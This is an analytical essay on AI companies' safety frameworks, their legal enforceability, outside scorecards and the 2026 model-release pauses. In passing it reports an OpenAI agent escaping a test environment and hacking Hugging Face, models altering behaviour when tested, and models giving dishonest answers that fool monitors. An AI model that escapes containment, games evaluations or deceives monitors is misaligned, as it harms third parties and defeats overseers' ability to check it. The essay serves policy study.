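Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has argued that the old promise distorted Anthropic's view of its own models. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. A harsher consequence makes the trigger less reliable when the company that would have to pause also decides whether the trigger has been met.

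Williams and Freund reach a similar conclusion by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about limits is better than a commitment the company won't follow. They disliked the change at first and changed their minds mainly because of the risk reports and the Roadmap.

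Gallagher, who writes about safety policies tracked by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, judges the rewrite more harshly, as part of a pattern in which companies abandon commitments that conflict with releasing a model. On this view, a promise that a company drops under pressure was never binding, because the company only needed to be bound when it was under pressure. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies "can and will easily" discard safety policies once they become inconvenient, because investors won't tolerate safety promises that reduce returns.

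That goes a little too far. The old policy also required the ASL-3 safeguards, and Anthropic built them even though they took a lot of engineering. It did not keep its promise when doing so might have meant losing its place at the frontier. This fits the prediction fairly well, but it means the policy did have an effect.

The two sides agree on a good deal. Gallagher writes that the old policy failed because its requirements "applied to Anthropic alone", which is close to Anthropic's own explanation. They disagree about what should follow. Gallagher wants outside bodies to write the standards, as happens in accounting. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic, by its own logic, should be pushing harder for regulation. They also think it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, which it could have kept whatever its competitors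 did.

On the firmness scale, the old promise to pause was at level 2. Anthropic decided for itself whether the trigger had been met and had a wide exception, but it had to publish key material about its assessments. The limited promise to delay that replaced this promise is at level 1, while the new reporting duty is at level 3. A firmer duty to report isn't equivalent to a firm promise to act, because, as Williams and Freund point out, reporting an unacceptable risk while defending a release won't cause the same alarm as a pause.

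### When readers can take a trigger in two ways

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework set the threshold for automated AI research at a model able to "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers soon told Anthropic that this could mean either doubling the speed at which AI systems as a whole improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, on 2 April 2026, Anthropic said that it meant the first.

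A company could comfortably meet the second reading and still fall well short of the first. In an example from Anthropic, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Two normal years bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81, so the first reading requires an 81-fold gain in a single year. Under the second reading, researchers become twice as productive. If algorithms then advance by two years' worth in one, they improve ninefold, while computing power still grows threefold. The total gain is 27, equal to a year and a half of normal progress. Even that estimate is generous, since doubling the research effort may not double the results.

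Anthropic chose the reading that makes the threshold harder to meet, so the duties attached to it would apply later. Anthropic said in its online log that the update didn't significantly change the substance of the policy, but it acknowledged in the policy's own changelog "some substantive changes" to reflect what it had intended.

The new wording left unclear whether AI could meet the doubling test by preventing a slowdown. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it could not, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. For example, if a chip shortage would have cut progress to 40% of its usual speed but AI tools kept it at 100%, the test would not be met, even though progress would be two and a half times as fast as it would have been without AI. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost would still cross the threshold. This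 choice is defensible, but more than half of all progress could depend on AI before the doubling test was met. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Whether its models have crossed it is a separate question about evidence.

OpenAI resolved a similar problem in a less reassuring way. Its framework requires safeguards against misalignment when a company-wide deployment involves a model at the High level for cybersecurity. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at that level. Gallagher reports that OpenAI argued at the time that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. In the framework's table, OpenAI mentions such autonomy in the column describing the risk but not in the column listing the required safeguards. OpenAI's reading is possible, but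 it is more natural to read the requirement as having no such condition.

Anthropic published its interpretation as a new version of its policy, so anyone could compare it with the old one. OpenAI gave its interpretation while justifying releasing a particular model. OpenAI also made the requirement depend on an ability that it said it had no robust way to test.

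## When can a company be held to what it wrote?

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was also a legal one. SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, took effect in January 2026, a month before OpenAI released the model. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of violating the law, and that a violation could lead to millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

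### What California made binding

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework has to describe the company's approach to a list of subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights and the risks from models used internally, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company must keep each commitment while it is in the framework, but can change or remove it as long as the company publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days.

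SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Legislators amended the bill to exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. So a company can publish a false statement about its safeguards without breaking this rule if it reasonably believed the statement.

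The exemption covers a company's statements but not its duty to comply with its framework. Suppose a company writes that its filters block 99% of dangerous requests. If careful tests supported that figure at the time, the company has a good defence even if later tests show 90%. But if it promises in its framework to repeat the tests within 30 days and misses the deadline through an honest mistake, the exemption doesn't protect it.

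Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as the law firm O'Melveny notes. Legislators lowered it from $10 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, so it took in $1 million roughly every eight minutes. The fine for a single violation would hardly matter to such a company, but a court case could still hurt it through bad publicity or by exposing internal documents.

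It also matters which document the law holds a company to. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) "our voluntary framework" and has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, has called the compliance framework weaker and complained that it has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic (2026) lists both documents on its website under its voluntary commitments, although California requires a framework.

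Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy probably doesn't breach the duty to comply. But the ban on misleading statements covers more than one document, so Anthropic could be liable if its Responsible Scaling Policy falsely describes its safeguards, even if the company could abandon a promise in the same policy without penalty.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mostly follows California's law. It also bans false or misleading statements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what legislators first approved. The law lets a new office in the state's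 financial regulator write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office might eventually set standards where the statute leaves companies to choose their own.

Illinois's SB 315 has the same maximum penalties and adds an annual audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other states requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The audits and the duty to have a framework start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor with access to internal records could find out whether a company delayed a decision about a threshold to avoid starting a deadline. But a compliance audit doesn't assess the framework itself, so a company that promised little could easily pass.

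The European Union sets more requirements for the framework itself. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show that a company meets the AI Act's binding duties on models with systemic risk. Signatories must define tiers of risk in measurable terms, including at least one that their models haven't reached. They must also explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, allow a safety margin, and estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far.

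Signatories send the full framework to the EU's AI Office but may publish only a summary, so the regulator may have much better evidence than the public. The AI Act caps fines for these companies at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue alone would be about $500 million.

### Promises to the public

Long before these laws, American regulators treated some voluntary promises as enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company for a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Facebook settled one such case in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

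In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, so it doesn't show that either company deceived anyone.

On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when one of the company's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive and that it knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards. He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may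 be true, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI described its own safeguards accurately.

Deception law doesn't fit safety frameworks well because it mainly protects customers. Someone choosing a chatbot may never have heard of the Preparedness Framework, and the victims of a catastrophe might not have been customers. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI is a public nuisance, a claim that depends on danger to the public and doesn't require anyone to have relied on a promise.

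### What investors can rely on

Securities law has the most developed way of sorting company statements. Its basic rule is that a company may not mislead investors about a material fact, one that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The law is more lenient toward two other kinds of statement.

Since 1995, federal law has protected listed companies from private lawsuits over many forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans, if the companies include meaningful warnings about what could go wrong or if investors can't prove that the company knew the statement was false. Warnings don't excuse a false statement about the present, and they can mislead if they present something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021, a federal appeals court let a case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, proceed partly because the company had allegedly known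 about a privacy bug when it repeated its general warnings.

The other is puffery, meaning praise or aspiration so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had resigned after violating the company's published ethics code. The judges held that the code was aspirational and did not promise that everyone would always follow it. Reading it as a promise could have turned almost any misconduct at a company with an ethics code into securities fraud.

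Massey Energy had less success with this argument. After an explosion killed 29 people at one of its coal mines in 2010, investors sued over its safety claims, including published accident rates that they alleged were false. In 2012 a judge let the case proceed. A safety framework may contain both kinds of language. The phrase "a top priority for us" resembles Hewlett-Packard's code, and a reported test score is closer to Massey's accident rates.

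In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about a company's belief that its contracts were legal, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. If a company told investors "we believe the risk is low" but omitted that its own safety team had concluded the opposite, phrasing the claim as a belief might not protect it from liability.

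The table shows roughly how the law treats the kinds of statement in a framework.

| Kind | Under SB 53 | Under US securities law |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Liability if materially false, unless honest and reasonable | Liability if materially false |
| Judgement | The same, though an honest and reasonable one is protected | Liability if insincere, or if it omits important facts about its basis |
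| Forecast | The same as for a judgement | Often protected by specific warnings |
| Commitment | A breach is punishable if the promise is in the legally required framework | A breach alone isn't fraud, but a promise the company never meant to keep can be |
| Aspiration | Very little to breach | Often puffery |

Some of these rules also require proof of the company's state of mind, which makes a case harder to win. Liability for a prospectus is stricter, because the company that issued the shares can be liable even for an honest mistake about a material fact. The 1995 protection for forward-looking statements doesn't apply to initial public offerings, but courts have a similar doctrine, so warnings still help the company.

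### Anthropic's policy and its prospectus

This may partly explain why Anthropic's share-offering filing of October 2026 is so long. Its risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

Anthropic describes its safety work more cautiously in its prospectus than in its policy. In the policy, it expects to keep meeting its own recommended standard on chemical and biological weapons, but does not guarantee it. In the prospectus, as quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), it warns that there is "no assurance" that its safeguards will prove adequate or that it will "correctly identify which capabilities require restriction". The two documents are compatible, but the warning about identifying capabilities is relevant to every safeguard that depends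 on a capability threshold.

The filing also does not state the worry about AI as Anthropic's own. In the document that sets out Claude's intended values, Anthropic writes that "we believe" AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history. In the filing, it writes that "Concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company about catastrophic or existential risks (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). This second statement only reports what people have said, so it would be true even if Anthropic thought they were wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. The wording supports him on the danger, although the filing also contains 69,800 words of warnings.

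Amodei made a stronger promise when the shares began trading on 19 November. According to NPR, he said that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure. The written policy commits Anthropic to delay only in particular situations that depend on competitors. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic won't pace development alone. Securities law covers speeches too, but a court might well treat Amodei's words as a forward-looking statement or puffery. Since Anthropic decides when it has enough confidence, the promise would be at level 1 on the firmness scale.

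The prospectus is more useful on who could change the rules. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board must consult before changing the policy, can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors. But the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them, according to NPR. Someone who read only the policy could easily think the trust was a more permanent check.

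A warning in a prospectus is weak evidence that the event is likely, because companies have a legal reason to list every serious thing that might go wrong. A prospectus's specific claim that a safeguard works deserves more weight than the same claim in a blog post, because a mistake could be expensive. If Anthropic were worth a trillion dollars and lost 1% of that after correcting such a claim, investors would lose $10 billion and might sue to recover some of it. That risk gives the company a reason to check the claim, but its checks can still miss something. And if no court has penalized the company for a claim, that may be only because nobody outside could investigate it.

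### Does the law reward vague promises?

If a company promised 20 safety reports a year, each within 30 days, and expected to be late with one, it would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a year under SB 53. If it promised "timely" reports instead, it would probably face no penalty for the same delay. Its lawyers would have good reason to prefer the vaguer word, even if its safety staff wanted the deadline.

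Anthropic describes a related problem in its filing, warning that regulators could use its disclosures to justify "more stringent requirements applicable to us compared to less transparent competitors". A company that publishes more gives regulators and investors more to use against it. Anthropic has an interest in making this argument, but the incentive to publish less is real. This doesn't prove that legal risk made Anthropic's policy vaguer, since the company gave other reasons for its 2026 rewrite.

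California's good-faith exemption partly solves the problem for findings and judgements, because a company can publish a precise figure without being punished for an honest and reasonable mistake. It does not help with precise commitments. Legislators could extend it to minor breaches that a company quickly admits, but they would then have to stop companies from treating every deadline as optional.

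The European approach requires companies to be precise, so that they can't escape liability by leaving out the details. This works only if the regulator rejects vague tiers and weak justifications. Illinois's auditors could help by reporting which clauses are too vague to check, though auditors paid by the company may hesitate to criticise it.

Companies can also set non-binding goals, like those in Anthropic's Roadmap. Holden Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he originally wanted safety policies to be "forcing functions" that would make companies work urgently on protections. Openly graded goals might preserve some of that pressure without the legal risk that discourages precise promises. Their value depends on whether anyone outside the company checks the grades.

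## Have companies kept their commitments, and how have outsiders graded them?

Some broken promises are easy to see. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that six of the companies that promised safety frameworks at the 2024 Seoul summit had still not published them: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. xAI published a framework, but it released Grok 4 without a model card (also called a system card), despite its commitment to share its test results. xAI's draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them. xAI left those thresholds out of the final version in August 2025.

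Most commitments are harder to check, so several groups have built scorecards. Depending on the scorecard, a good grade can mean that a company wrote a thorough policy, published a lot about its work, or behaved well.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as safety testing, security and watermarking. Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all sixteen companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI met 25 of the 30, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Apple 13%. The average was 53%.

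These scores measure disclosure. The team used only information the companies had released themselves, though only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. A company could therefore score zero on a commitment it had kept without telling anyone. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model), but a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences.

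High scores can mislead too. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images, although only eight made models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company did something else that worked against those steps. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse material.

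The average score for protecting model weights is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results. Only five companies scored above zero and none scored above 66.7%, so the average can't be higher than 20.8%, which is consistent with the abstract's figure but not the one in the results.

Two of the four authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on 363 (75.6%). All four settled the rest by discussion. They call the initial agreement substantial, which seems generous. Slightly more than half of the final scores were positive, so two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. That makes Cohen's kappa about 0.51, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The authors attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments, such as "empowering trust and safety teams".

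In 2024 *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done about each commitment, and all except Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on testing and watermarking but less evidence that companies were sharing information or helping outsiders report problems, which broadly matches the scores.

### Grading the text of the frameworks

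Researchers at GovAI proposed a rubric for grading safety frameworks in 2024. It has seven broad criteria, such as robustness, and 21 indicators, and graders give a framework a letter from A to F on each criterion. The researchers didn't grade any frameworks themselves, so SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, set out to do it with a more detailed method.

Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. They deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, so low scores partly reflect how young the field is. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median.

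SaferAI grades only what a company has written in its framework. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will", so the scores partly reflect how firmly a company words its commitments. SaferAI acknowledges that the scores don't measure quality. A company could score well for defining a capability threshold even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model wouldn't reach it. Anthropic's score of 34% is also out of date, because it applies to version 2.2 of the company's policy, which predates the 2026 rewrite.

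One researcher initially scored three of the four parts of the assessment, and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more then reviewed everything for consistency. The team published its reasoning for all 780 scores, more than 100,000 words, so a company can point to the exact sentence it disputes. But because only one person initially scored each item, the process doesn't show how often two people working separately would agree.

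The authors disclose that SaferAI also helped G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, which came third with 24%. They did not necessarily favour G42, since a framework written with SaferAI's advice would probably fit SaferAI's criteria anyway.

### A panel's overall verdict

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on their policies, disclosure and conduct, using 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence includes test results, whistleblower policies, military work and lobbying, as well as the text of the frameworks. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

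The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, recruited seven outside experts in AI and governance and says it chose people without conflicts of interest. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts agreed.

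Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ in the winter edition to C in the summer edition, when it scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Between editions, the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer. Without one of those changes, OpenAI might have kept its C+.

The institute also campaigns. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. In November 2026 the institute publicly criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The outside experts set the grades, but the institute chose the indicators and collected the evidence.

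Five of the nine companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. Reviewers used the answers as evidence for their grading, so the answers aren't responses to the grades. The institute can't independently verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation.

### What the scorecards leave out

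| Scorecard | What it grades | Who graded | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | What companies disclosed about their White House promises | Two authors, then all four | 83% to 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues | What companies wrote in their frameworks | Four researchers | 34% to 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Policy, disclosure and conduct together | Seven outside experts | C+ to F |

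A company's ranking depends a good deal on what the graders looked at, so two rankings that disagree could both be right. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta wrote more explicitly about threat scenarios and monitoring. AI Lab Watch, which also looked at research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

None of these scorecards grades the evidence for individual claims. For example, Anthropic (2026) says in its Roadmap that it can make the case that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models is "very low (though not negligible)". Anthropic could get the same marks whether or not this claim was true. Wang's team would ask whether Anthropic had published its safety evaluations, and SaferAI would ask whether its framework described a way of assessing the risk. The Future of Life Institute's experts would consider Anthropic's testing as part of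 a grade for a whole area.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, has a separate project on companies' safety claims that comes closer to doing this. The Future of Life Institute says the project was last updated in September 2025, and Anthropic's current models are all newer than that.

### Anthropic's review of its own record

Anthropic also reviewed its own compliance in October 2024 and reported four lapses in its first year under its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had changed the tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, though the policy arguably required an update. Some tests had lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability, such as asking it to reason step by step, or taking several answers and keeping the best. In one area, Anthropic hadn't designed its tests to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy,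 which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

Two of the four lapses can be identified because the policy contained numbers. If Anthropic had promised to test "regularly" and with "an adequate margin", it could have run the same tests and had two fewer lapses to report. Counting admitted breaches is a bad way to compare companies, because a company that promises nothing specific will usually have none to admit.

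By contrast, Anthropic had described the missing test methods in an internal report, and outsiders would have struggled to discover them if the company hadn't volunteered the information. It deserves some credit for disclosing them. But it also judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and no outside reviewer confirmed this.

Anthropic responded partly by relaxing the rules. It lengthened the interval between tests and noted in the new policy that it couldn't yet make confident predictions about the safety margin. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it should track its compliance better. It is reasonable to stop promising something that nobody can measure. But with looser rules, the next review could find fewer lapses even if the tests were no better.

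### Who graded the Roadmap?

The Roadmap is a better test of whether public goals work without binding promises. Its clearest success is Anthropic's goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which the company had "moderate confidence" of reaching by January 2027. *Previous goals* (2026) explains why Anthropic declared the goal met in October. The company had built an automated system and compared it with outsiders competing for rewards to get past Anthropic's biological weapons filters. In 24 comparisons, covering eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human entry 23 times and tied once. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months.

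These are impressive results, and comparing the system with the best entry each time is a fair way to represent hundreds of people. But the reported comparison covers only biological weapons, while the original goal also included chemical ones. Anthropic designed the comparison, ran it and decided that it had passed. It promised a fuller account, which would let outsiders check some of this.

Other goals had less tidy endings:

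| Goal | Original deadline | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Study of how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic later decided not to set a follow-up goal |
| Inventory for an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Deadline moved to 30 September; "broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Checks that Claude's training and behaviour match its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly done |

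Anthropic gave reasons for each change. It moved the May deadline ten days beforehand because it wanted the same staff to work on more urgent security improvements. It stopped one of its checks on training data because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. These reasons are plausible, and few companies publish anything similar. Yet Anthropic did not describe any goal as missed in the twelve entries in the Roadmap's log up to 19 October. A stricter grader might have called the third goal in the table missed, since Anthropic admitted testing its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended.

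That goal is also a small test of Anthropic's confidence levels. The company had "high confidence" in the parts that didn't depend on interpretability (methods for studying what happens inside a model) and "moderate confidence" in the parts that did. By October, all its recent system cards included evidence from interpretability. Anthropic fell short on testing its arguments, which seems to belong mostly to the high-confidence part. One case isn't enough to show that Anthropic's confidence levels are unreliable, but a reader could keep a tally of such cases as more goals fall due.

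### The pauses of 2026

In late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI held back models, and it isn't always clear whether they had to.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. The company based this on "what we expect from future models", not on current ones, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In a document dated the day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Techkoll, citing the *Financial Times*, described the announcement as activating part of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

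As Williams and Freund describe the policy, meeting this threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap. This probably changed little at first, because Anthropic had already finished the jailbreak project and set two other relevant goals for January, on investigating attacks automatically and monitoring its own AI development. Anthropic can also change the Roadmap whenever it likes. It had retired the only goal under the alignment heading three weeks earlier, so by November the commitment covered less.

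The announcement didn't clearly oblige Anthropic to get outside review either, because that duty applies only if a particular model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic's determination was about the progress it expected to make.

On 30 November, Amodei announced steps likely to cost more. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse weren't good enough for more capable models, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The pause would last six weeks, or longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one model.

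News reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also describes a pause on releases, but Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company delayed training. Amodei's quoted words clearly support a pause on releases, though Anthropic may have delayed training too. The difference matters to anyone checking in January, because a company can keep training a model without releasing it.

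The policy doesn't seem to have required the pause. Amodei calls Anthropic's steps "voluntary and unilateral" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He applied a higher standard than the policy's minimum for filters, and didn't cite the promise to delay when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors. Since April, Anthropic has also stated in the policy that it is free to pause even when it doesn't have to.

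One of the steps did fulfil an earlier promise. In an essay earlier that autumn, Amodei had committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic had brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture by the end of November. Anthropic would get no credit for this under SaferAI's method, because the promise was in an essay, not the framework.

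OpenAI's pause on Astra in August is harder to classify. The company's framework requires it to halt development when a model reaches the Critical level, and OpenAI didn't decide that Astra had reached that level until 1 September. On a strict reading, the pause was therefore a precaution. But if OpenAI was already treating Astra as Critical in August because it couldn't rule this out, the framework required the pause.

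| Act | Did an earlier commitment require it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic pursues its Roadmap goals after 10 November | Yes, though it can change the goals |
| Anthropic brings in outside evaluators | Yes, because of a promise made that autumn |
| Anthropic pauses releases and limits employees' use of a model | Apparently not |
| Anthropic tries waiting two weeks before using new models to train others | Apparently not |
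| OpenAI pauses work on Astra | Unclear |

A delay that costs a company sales is better evidence that it takes a risk seriously than a promise alone. But outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic gave up, because they don't know how close its delayed models were to release. The pause was also voluntary, so Anthropic could end it in January with weak filters without breaking its promise about releases, as long as the filters were no worse than its first version.

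## What makes a measured finding strong or weak?

The strength of a measured finding depends on whether the method would have revealed a problem if there had been one. Anthropic will depend on such findings in January, when it has to decide whether its filters are good enough to end its pause on releases.

System cards and risk reports draw mainly on six kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it commonly misleads |
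|---|---|---|
| Automated test | That a model can do a set task, and how often | A low score may come from a half-hearted attempt |
| Trial of whether a model helps people | How much better people do with the model than without it | The volunteers or the task may not resemble the real threat |
| Expert attempts to break safeguards | That someone can get past a safeguard | The experts may have had too little time |
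| Staff survey | What the model's heaviest users think of it | People misjudge their own work, or sense which answer the company expects |
| Usage monitoring | That some misuse happened | Misuse outside the monitored traffic leaves no trace |
| No observed incidents | That a common and conspicuous failure is unlikely | Nobody may have been in a position to notice |

In most of this evidence, a success proves more than a failure. If a model completes a task once, it can do the task, but a failure may be due to the model, the instructions or bad luck. Likewise, a successful attack proves that a safeguard has a hole, but a failed attack may only mean that the attackers gave up early. Safety claims usually depend on failures, the weaker evidence, because a company wants to show what a model can't do or what attackers can't get past.

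### How tests mislead

A test is saturated when models score so close to the top that it can't separate a good model from a much better one. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat the best human results on every task in the company's automated tests of AI research ability, according to *Section 2*, part of an online summary of the system card. Low scores on those tests had once been evidence that a model couldn't do much research, but scores this high didn't show how much more the model could do. Anthropic still judged that it couldn't replace the company's researchers, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model.

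One of the tasks was to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip. Mythos Preview's best result was a 399-fold speedup, compared with 190-fold for Claude Opus 4.6 and 252-fold for the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may have been worse at this task than Opus 4.5, but a best result also depends on luck and on how many attempts the testers allowed.

Testers can also underestimate a model by not pushing it to its full ability, as Anthropic admitted doing in its first year under its policy. For example, they might allow the model too few attempts at a task, when someone who wants to misuse it can keep trying. If a model solves a task in 20% of attempts, a single attempt will probably fail, but ten attempts have an 89% chance of including at least one success.

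The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that models now distinguish tests from real use and "alter their behaviour accordingly" (quoted in Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*). Anthropic argues that this only partly undermines its tests for dangerous aims. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks it undermines them much more if a model has such aims. That seems right, since such a model would have the most to gain from behaving well during tests.

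Finally, some tests don't measure what their names suggest. An "attack success rate" depends heavily on how the testers count. If each attempt to get past a safeguard has a 5% chance of working, a team that counts single attempts will report 5%, while a team that gives each attacker ten attempts will report about 40% for the same safeguard. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research showing that many published comparisons of this kind have low validity. They also cite a study in which models gave dishonest answers that fooled every automated monitor the researchers tried. An answer can look like dangerous instructions but be useless, so a monitor that reads only the answer may count it as a successful attack.

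### What a clean record proves

A score needs an error bar, or at least the number of questions behind it. One of Anthropic's tests measures how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the newer Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model, Model 2, scored 62.8%, according to Mowshowitz. If each model had answered 200 independent questions, chance alone could put two equally good models almost ten points apart. The 4.5-point drop from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 could then easily be due to chance, but Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 would probably be real.

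A perfect score needs an error bar too. Suppose a safeguard stops every harmful request in a test of n requests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

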